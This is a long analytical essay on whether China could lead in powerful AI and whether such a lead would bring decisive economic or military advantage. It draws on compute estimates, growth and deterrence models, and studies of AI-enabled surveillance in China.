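This comparison measures the gap between open and closed models, which may differ from the gap between China and the United States. Both open models are Chinese and the closed ones are American, but American companies also release open models, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed. If the best open model is Chinese, China is at most as far behind as that model, and may be closer. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about anything except cyber capabilities.

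Another difficulty is that Epoch AI's figures support two estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones and an average of 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. Both estimates can be right because progress comes in jumps. If the leader has just jumped, a follower may match what the leader had four months ago and still need much longer to match what the leader has today. AISI gives the same caution about its own result, which does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

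The tests mostly cover models that companies have released, at least to selected partners. Powerful AI would probably exist inside a laboratory before anyone outside could test it, so the lead that matters for Premise 1 is between unreleased models. Outsiders can't measure how capable those models are on either side.

### The gap in compute

Compute figures vary more than model figures, largely because people count different things. Anthropic cites figures that put Huawei's computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. They come from an analysis of the two companies' product plans and assume that both deliver what they have planned. The unit is total processing performance, which measures how much arithmetic the chips can do, but not how fast their memory is or how well they work together in large clusters. The comparison covers only new production, not chips already installed,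 and leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the American side and Huawei's competitors on the Chinese side. Anthropic doesn't say how many working chips the analysis expects Huawei to make, though that may be the least certain number in it.

Anthropic's other figure, an 11-fold American advantage in the compute each country can use, comes from a study of what would happen if the United States tightened its controls. It should therefore include any foreign chips Chinese companies still manage to get. 80,000 Hours' more recent *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the present American advantage at about 16-fold. The two figures are inconsistent, because tighter controls should push the ratio above 16 instead of down to 11. Presumably the studies count different chips or look at different years. The order of magnitude is reliable, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to use in calculations.

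It seems clear that China uses far more compute than it makes. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a ratio three times as large as the one for compute available in the two countries. American chips make up much of the difference, and by the end of next year they should supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute.

National totals also don't show how thinly China's chips are spread among the companies that train models. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the better-known Chinese start-ups, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Beijing pooled the country's chips, it could run a much larger project than any start-up can manage, but this would leave other Chinese companies short of chips, and the project would still have to compete with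 American laboratories that are adding data centres quickly.

### The gap in adoption

China looks stronger in adoption when measured by downloads of open models than by paying customers or habitual users. Its low prices help. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models. But 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

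Jeffrey Ding doubts that China will adopt AI faster than the United States once its models are good enough. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers such as Alibaba. This is only an analogy, but a close one, since most firms would use AI through the cloud.

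Adoption affects who builds powerful AI first only indirectly, through the revenue that pays for chips. It matters much more to the weak version of the argument.

### How a follower could get there first

Most of the methods Chinese laboratories use to keep up with American ones can't put them ahead. Epoch AI distinguishes three methods that a laboratory with little compute can use: inventing better algorithms than its rivals, copying their inventions, and training on the outputs of their models. Only invention could put the laboratory ahead. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese laboratories will out-invent American ones, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments.

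Proponents often point to China's other strengths, such as its engineers, electricity and data. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that none of these makes up for the shortage of chips at the frontier. She grants that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra electricity can't replace missing chips. She also cites research which found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. On data, she notes that American and Chinese laboratories mostly train on the same, largely Western, internet. 80,000 Hours is more impressed by China's talent, and observes that more Chinese researchers now stay in China. Both can be true, since a country can keep more of its graduates without attracting back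 those who left.

China would no longer depend on American policy if it could make enough good chips itself. But one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. DeepSeek is nevertheless adapting its software to Huawei's chips, Tom's Hardware reports. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

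Ding warns that export controls could speed up China's effort to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Even if so, that answers only part of the concern, because Chinese AI companies had little reason to use inferior domestic chips until the controls restricted their access to Nvidia's.

**Foreign chips** are the best-documented route. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. 80,000 Hours describes another network that replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of a made-up brand. Some purchases are legal. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year that fall just under the export limits.

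Renting chips abroad matters more than smuggling them. American rules restricted the sale of chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips in other countries. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to rented servers over the internet could have taken months. Renting can keep a laboratory close to the frontier, but it is a poor way to overtake a leader who owns far more chips and whose government can cut off access to rented ones, as Washington has begun to do.

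**Distillation.** 80,000 Hours reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

Estimates differ on how much a laboratory gains from distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation could make compute several times more effective, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap in models, which would be equivalent to having four times as many chips. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says he thinks people have oversold it. He writes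 that distillation gives a laboratory an efficient start on teaching its own model to reason, but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

Researchers quoted by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be 13 months behind based on compute alone, but tests show a gap of half that, six and a half months. The 13-month figure is itself an estimate. If analysts attribute the whole difference to distillation, they also credit it with everything Chinese engineers worked out for themselves, including DeepSeek's well-known savings on chips.

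A White House memorandum from April 2026 claimed that distilled models only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Noah Lebovic (2026) quotes it in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, but thinks the claim is out of date and offers the cyber capabilities of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 fit the memorandum better, with near-parity on exam questions but large gaps on private or difficult practical tasks. Either way, distillation is limited as a route to being first, because a laboratory can't learn from a model its rival hasn't built and can't easily learn from one its rival won't release. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

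**Theft of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copied them would have the model itself. Theft is the only route that could close the gap overnight. Aschenbrenner based his warning on American laboratories' weak security and did not describe a known theft of a frontier model. This is weak evidence either way, because the victim of a skilled theft might not notice it or might not announce it. The thief would still have far less compute to run the model and train its successor, so after a single theft the original owner could regain the lead by continuing its work. A theft would matter most if the stolen model could do AI research by itself.

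If American companies paused AI development for a long time and Chinese ones did not, China would eventually take the lead. This might take longer than the six or seven months that the tests suggest, because that lag reflects a period when Chinese laboratories could learn from new American models. During a pause they would soon run out of new ones, and would have to make advances on their own with much less compute. Nobody has tried a long pause, so there is no direct evidence of how fast they would progress. It is therefore harder than Amodei's rule implies to tell from the benchmarks how much American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

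### What China is trying to do

These routes matter less if China's leaders aren't trying to build powerful AI. Anthropic describes their most prominent programme, the AI+ Initiative, as giving high priority to integrating AI into China's economy and state, which is a different goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is weak. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement.

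Beijing's behaviour over chips supports this view. In January 2026 Washington approved the sale to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect the domestic chip industry. If Beijing thought powerful AI was two years away and would decide everything, it would probably have bought every H200 it could get. It may be preparing for a longer race, in which independence from American suppliers matters more than a year of faster progress, but that would still mean it does not expect the decisive moment as soon as Amodei does.

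Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called artificial general intelligence his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company would aim beyond it, at superintelligence. These statements are probably sincere, although American executives also say such things to attract money and staff. The statements show that a Chinese project exists, but not that the state will supply the chips. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese companies may instead be competing to make cheap models that are good enough, although it also sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in general intelligence.

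The evidence suggests that the leadership mainly wants to spread AI, while several laboratories want to build the most capable systems they can. This could change quickly, since the party-state can redirect companies and money once it decides to. Qian's observation that outsiders often mistake ambitions in central policy documents for achievements is a reason not to assume it has already done so. But it could also be a mistake to infer from a plan to put AI in every factory that the leadership isn't pushing for the frontier, since it may want both.

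No autocracy besides China is close to leading in AI. Anthropic describes China as the only country other than the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier. A rich Gulf monarchy could buy chips or host data centres, and in an emergency it might seize them. It would then have American hardware, but not the researchers to train a leading model or any way to replace the chips.

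### Being close and being first

Most of this evidence suggests that China will stay close. It has done so for more than three years with a fraction of the compute, and SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. If that delay keeps halving, it will shrink without ever becoming the lead that would be alarming.

Chinese developers don't sound confident of winning. TheWhiteBox's *US China war guide for 2026 part two* reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen models puts the chance of beating OpenAI at "20% or less", and that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, suspects the gap is widening. Both men work for companies that want more chips, so they may have reason to sound pessimistic. A 20% chance would still matter to proponents, who think the stakes are permanent dictatorship.

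A Chinese laboratory could be first if it made a breakthrough that needs little compute, if American laboratories stopped development, or if it stole a model at the right moment. Epoch AI can't rule out such a breakthrough, but it expects recursive self-improvement to favour whoever has the most compute. The gap in models could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same, which would make being close behind less valuable. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about what could happen, but the measurements don't suggest that China is likely to be first unless American policy changes a great deal.

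Export controls are part of that policy, and their effect on the supply of chips is clearer than their effect on models. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% when Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require permits for exporting AI chips. According to Anthropic, executives at Chinese laboratories name the chip shortage as a chief constraint. It is harder to say how many months the controls have added to the lead. The gap between American and Chinese models has not grown steadily since 2023, although Washington tightened its rules several times. Anthropic believes China might have caught up without the controls. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, instead sees the narrowing scores as a reason to question how useful the restrictions are.

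A better test began late in 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres abroad lend capacity to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu delayed its next releases because it had access to fewer advanced chips. If Chinese models fall to nine months behind, supporters of the controls will have their strongest evidence so far. But American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at around the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure worked.

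## Economic and military models of decisive advantage

Premise 2 is that the first to build powerful AI gains a decisive advantage. Bostrom defines this as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination, without specifying the means. A country could do so by conquest, or by growing so much richer than everyone else that nobody could resist it. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale applies a narrower military test, under which a state must be able to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

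A lead in AI brings a decisive economic or military advantage only if several steps happen before the rival catches up. The leader's better AI has to speed up its research, the research has to raise economic output and produce better weapons, and the weapons have to defeat a country that can retaliate with nuclear missiles. Researchers can measure some of the early steps, but they have only models of the economic ones, and they can't test whether the weapons would defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

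### What a lead in models is worth

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. If capability itself grew at this rate, a country with a six-month lead would have a model 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as its rival's. A 24-month lead would make its model 2^(24/4), or 64, times as capable.

Both numbers compare the lengths of the tasks that models can complete, not military power. A factor of 64 is the difference between a model that can work alone for an hour and one that can do more than a week's work. The country with the better model won't have 64 times as many missiles, or missiles that fly 64 times as far. Shipyards, explosives, test ranges and trained crews all limit what it can do with better designs, and none of them doubles every four months. But the factor can also understate an advantage.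 If finding a way into a rival's command network takes a week of unbroken work, a model that can work for only an hour may never succeed.

The capability advantage that a lead in time gives depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would make the leader's capability 64 times greater, as much as a two-year lead would at the present rate. Recursive self-improvement matters so much to Premise 2 because it could speed up progress and so widen the gap in capability without any change in the lead in time.

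### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Against this works the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if

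(return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where an efficiency gain equivalent to 2.7 times as much compute adds about 6.5 points. The product passes 1 if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

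They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. In early 2025, it was unclear from studies whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's models have since gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. That gives a product of about 0.6. At that strength, the loop adds to progress, but growth would gradually slow if the supply of researchers and chips stopped rising.

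The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated their gains. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and there is good evidence that the figure is rising, so the newest models may already be closer to the threshold. Two of Cunningham's group, in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. There might be little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, and finds that improvements can begin to amplify one another before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid without this amplification, so speed alone is a poor guide to whether it has begun.

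Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not extend to weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI may become extremely good at tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making software run faster, but improve much more slowly at tasks that require messy real-world experiments. Detecting a submarine seems closer to the second kind. Some gains are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. A shortage of compute for experiments could slow research too.

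If none of these limits holds, the strong version of Premise 2 becomes much more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with only slightly different technical skill could then end up with very different amounts of power.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The economic route to dominance starts from a country's share of world output. The United States produces about 25%, or a third as much as everyone else combined. At 90% it would produce nine times as much as everyone else, a 27-fold increase in the ratio. Reaching that share takes ln(27)/*g* years, where *g* is the difference between the annual growth rates of the United States and the rest of the world, measured in logarithms. If *g* were 0.2, the ratio would rise by 22% a year and the United States would reach 90% in about 16.5 years. If *g* were 1.0, the ratio would nearly triple every year and it would take 3.3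 years.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. In a growth model from the research organisation RAND, covering 2025 to 2045, adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to an economy's annual growth, which is very large by historical standards. If one country alone had that advantage and kept it, it would still need nearly 90 years to reach 90% of world output.

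Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a much larger advantage could arise. Today an economy can't simply manufacture more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can: output pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In Forethought's simplest version, output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

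where Y₀ is output at the start and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In this equation, the larger economy's output eventually heads to infinity, and by that point an economy that started half as large has only doubled. Real economies would run into physical limits first, but by then the gap could be huge. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

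Trade makes the argument harder for a single country. If the United States has 25% of world output and all other countries trade freely with each other, they behave like one larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the United States might exceed half alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies are already above half. Cutting off trade would reduce their output, because no country produces everything a modern economy needs, but an economy that doubles every year could soon recover even from a two-thirds fall.

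The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy it, reverse-engineer it, steal it or learn from the announcement that it works. The leader's own companies would help them, because American AI would be most valuable where it could direct workers and machines, and most of those are outside the United States. If an American system taught a German factory to build a new kind of robot, the robots and the knowledge of how to make them would then be in Germany.

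A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because nobody would be left to bribe or recruit. That might prevent leaks from the laboratory, but the German factory would still have the robots. Forethought concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

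A democracy would find such an effort difficult because it would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and Forethought expects many Americans to object to shutting out other democracies. The United States might do it anyway if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, but the dominant country would then no longer be the democracy described in Premise 5. Forethought thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend today's chip controls and try to outgrow the authoritarian countries together. This resembles Amodei's entente, but each country that joins is another place the technology can spread from.

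Space could make a lead permanent more easily than it could create one. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources would dwarf the rest. But unless the first to arrive can take nearly everything, a country with 60% of world output might get only about 60% of those resources.

### A simulation of two rival blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three and 24 months. After that, the gaps close or widen by themselves. They widen if better AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. They can also widen without one. When hardware is plentiful, the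 condition is

βρ > cs,

where β is how much developers learn from having their AI in use, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, c is the speed at which the follower catches up by copying, and s is the speed at which the gap in use would otherwise close.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years. The ranges cover economies where investment responds quickly or slowly.

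| Initial advantage | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24 | 34–38 | 39–46 |
| 6 months | 20–22 | 27–33 | 45–53 |
| 12 months | 20–21 | 23–34 | 46–57 |
| 24 months | 20–22 | 16–21 | 58–62 |

A longer initial advantage hardly affects whether the gap closes, but it affects how far the gap widens within 20 years. In the runs where the gap widened more slowly, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average, an ordinary difference between large economies.

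The last column depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so it isn't the probability of economic dominance. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew the parameter that controls this from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so more than 60% of the runs assumed one from the start. Sytsma found no historical evidence for β and ρ and let both vary between 0 and 1. The simulation is more useful for showing which feedbacks matter than how likely they are.

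Sytsma's simulations give some support to people who want early restrictions. When the follower acted only once the leader was five times richer, a strong programme to deny the leader chips and slow its research prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of runs with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of runs without one. Acting earlier worked better. This is a reason for democracies to act early if they expect to be the follower, or fear becoming it, and it is equally a reason for China to act early.

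With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower produces in ten. But Sytsma writes that economic dominance of this kind doesn't imply the power to coerce. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI.

### From the laboratory to the army

Wealth and new technology become military power only after armed forces have bought equipment, trained people to use it and worked out how to fight with it. Jeffrey Ding expects this to take decades with AI, because it did with earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread through whole economies. *Engines of Power*, his study of electricity with Allan Dafoe, argues that such technologies change warfare broadly but late, and that they favour countries whose civilian industry has mastered them. Thomas Edison opened his first central power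 station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920, because owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. If powerful AI took as long, a lead of months would disappear well before any army had adapted to the technology.

Electricity couldn't do research, but an AI system that could design equipment, write its software, plan the training and run robotic factories might remove much of the delay. Aschenbrenner has something like this in mind when he writes in Situational Awareness that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The comparison partly supports him, because a nuclear weapon doesn't have to spread through an economy before it matters, and less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the destruction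 of Hiroshima. AI might find another invention of that kind. But the bomb also required a vast industrial effort, and the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 did not let Washington rule the Soviet Union.

The reply is more convincing for some weapons than for others. A cyberweapon is software, so its makers can use it soon after they write it, but drones, satellites and interceptors have to be built in factories. If the normal delay is 40 years and the lead is two, AI would have to speed up the whole process 20-fold, including building factories, making weapons and training soldiers. Automated research would speed up design first. None of Ding's historical cases involved a technology that could improve itself, so they don't prove that the other steps can't speed up too. They do put the burden of proof on people who expect that to happen within months.

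### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on anything Russia considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave this example when he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed their 2025 Foreign Affairs article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They argue that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons or money than on who cares more and will run a greater risk of escalation. As long as each side can retaliate after a first strike, AI could make one of them much stronger without letting it dominate the other.

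An attacker could take away the other side's ability to retaliate by destroying all its weapons, cutting the networks its leaders use to order a launch, or intercepting whatever it fired.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. They have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided. AI might find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. Winter-Levy doubts that this will be enough. Underwater drones have little endurance, and a complete network would need sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation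 for at least 20 years.

Submarines used to be easier to find. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. AI could give one side a similar advantage for a time. But to use that advantage in an attack, it would also have to find missiles kept elsewhere. Russia and China keep some of theirs on trucks, which they move often and hide in tunnels and under bridges or netting.

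The attacker has to hit nearly everything at once. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). In the other 40%, at least one would survive, and Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A missile defence that stopped 95% of those would let ten through. The chances would not actually be independent, since a breakthrough in sensors might expose every submarine, and an unknown flaw might make the sensors miss them all. But the attacker could not test for that flaw without starting the war.

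Command networks may be more vulnerable to AI, because they run partly on software, and models such as Mythos Preview already find software flaws by themselves. Disabling these networks still might not prevent a launch. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.

AI could also help the side that is hiding its forces. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Lonergan (2025) thinks there is a great deal of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. Lonergan contrasts predictions of a disarming strike with Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". A decoy that fools a sensor is usually cheaper than a better sensor, though nobody knows whether that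 would hold if only one side had superintelligence.

A political leader would then have to trust the plan. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. Mother Jones (2006) reported a similar case without AI, in which the defence analysts Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American first strike that destroyed Russia's entire arsenal, even though they assumed American weapons would work much less well than expected. Twenty years later, the United States still treats Russia as able to retaliate.

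Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine deterrence. Military planners have long considered strikes against a rival's nuclear forces, and a successful one could start and end a war within hours. He expects AI-assisted research to make the necessary systems practical. Lalwani agrees that a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus", and much of the case she and Winter-Levy make assumes that a rival has time to respond. A country six months behind would have AI as capable as the leader's was six months earlier, which at today's pace is probably good enough to design decoys and better hiding places. If capability doubled every month, AI that far behind might not be good enough.

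Even with faster research, the attacker must still build and deploy thousands of sensors, drones or interceptors, doing much of this where the rival can see. Deterrence fails in this way only if the attacker's manufacturing speeds up as well as its research, and if the rival doesn't use its weapons, or threaten to, while it still has them.

That last condition also makes a decisive advantage dangerous for the country that holds it. A commentary from the institute LawAI argues that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if AI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins. Countries that feared losing their ability to retaliate would take great risks to keep it. A proponent can answer that an autocracy able to launch a disarming strike would be worse than a democracy able to do so. That is probably right, but it reduces the strong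 version to a choice between two very dangerous outcomes, which is a weak basis for promising security.

### What the weak version needs

To influence rules, norms and markets, the leader needs something that other countries want and can't easily get elsewhere, for long enough that they come to depend on it. It doesn't need an intelligence explosion or a way to find submarines. Diffusion can help create that dependence. If American AI runs the German factory, Germany gains the robots but may also come to rely on American models, chips and standards. Forethought points out that much depends on competition among the sellers. A single American company could keep most of the profit, while several rivals would leave most of it with the Germans, who could also threaten to switch. Chinese models are only months behind and often cheaper, so the United States gets limited leverage from its lead in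 models alone and more from its much larger lead in compute.

A country with a lead in AI could also coerce others without dominating the world. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). The others rely on an ally's protection or have none. China wouldn't need to defeat the American deterrent to threaten Vietnam with better drones or shut down its power grid, and a lead of a year or two in AI might make such threats more effective. Even if the strong version of Premise 2 is false, the premise can still describe a serious danger to countries in Vietnam's position.

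Deterrence, if it survives, would also protect China's government. A democracy with the lead in AI could not then force Beijing to stop repressing its own citizens, any more than the United States can force Moscow to do so today.

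## Statistical studies of surveillance and repression at home

Economists have tested whether today's surveillance tools help an autocracy suppress unrest, mainly using data on facial recognition in China. The tools seem to help somewhat. Premise 3 makes the much stronger claim of authoritarian lock-in, and the argument for the step from suppressing unrest to lock-in is theoretical.

### Why rulers need people to obey

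According to *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in 1989, in a country of about 16 million. That is about one employee for every 160 people and at least one informant for every 32. The regime still fell that autumn, after security forces did not shoot at the crowds that filled the streets of Leipzig in October.

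An officer ordered to fire on a crowd has to guess whether the regime will survive. He will be better off having obeyed if it does, and having refused if it falls. So he and the other officers watch one another. A regime can look solid for decades because everyone expects everyone else to obey, then collapse within days once they stop expecting it. Soldiers, police, censors and officials all face some version of this choice.

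AI could remove the choice in stages. Watching people is the easiest job to automate. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, who point out that no one has to pay a program to read text messages or track movements, and that citizens who assume the state is watching change their behaviour without any physical repression. Deciding whom to arrest is harder but still mostly analysis. The arrest itself requires a human officer or one of Aschenbrenner's robotic police.

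Even then, the ruler would depend on some people until AI could also maintain itself. If a few hundred engineers ran a system that had replaced a million police officers, the ruler would have far fewer people to fear, but each could do much more damage.

### How autocracies end

An autocracy can end through a mass uprising, a coup by insiders, a crisis of succession or defeat in war. AI would probably help autocrats most against uprisings. Surveillance can identify the organisers before a crowd forms, and if one forms anyway, the regime can use machines, which, unlike soldiers, won't defect if the regime seems likely to lose.

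It is less clear how much this protects a ruler. Yoo and Moon (2025) write in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that most authoritarian leaders lose power to regime insiders, through coups for example, and that research on digital repression mostly overlooks these rivals. Democracy Digest describes mass protest as the biggest threat to the typical authoritarian regime today. Both could be right, because a coup often removes the leader but leaves the regime in place. AI could read the generals' messages, and conspirators could not persuade robot bodyguards to join them, although the conspirators might include the people who run the robots.

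Succession would remain a problem, since even a ruler with perfect surveillance eventually dies. Within a month of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, his colleagues arrested his widow and three of her allies with the help of the unit that had guarded him. An AI guard would also have to take orders from someone new. The ruler could name an heir in advance and program the system to accept no other successor, but this would help only if his rivals couldn't change the program.

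War is different because the outcome depends on the enemy's strength. Nuclear weapons already protect China, Russia and North Korea from invasion, so AI adds little to their security. An autocracy without nuclear weapons would gain more security from AI, but only if its forces could match its enemy's.

### Facial recognition in China

The strongest causal evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

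Police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. This makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure, since a prefecture with a lot of facial recognition may have more unrest than its neighbours simply because police buy more where they expect unrest.

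Beraja and colleagues get around this by using the weather, which affects unrest but which the police can't control. They predict unrest from 18 weather measures, including thunder, rain and wind, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then ask whether equally favourable weather produced less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. In simplified form, their equation is

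U = aS + bW + c(W × S),

where U is unrest, W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and S is the stock of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates are b ≈ 0.92 and c ≈ −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. If the stock is one standard deviation larger, unrest rises by only 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police had bought surveillance cameras as well, the effect of the weather fell by half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had bought.

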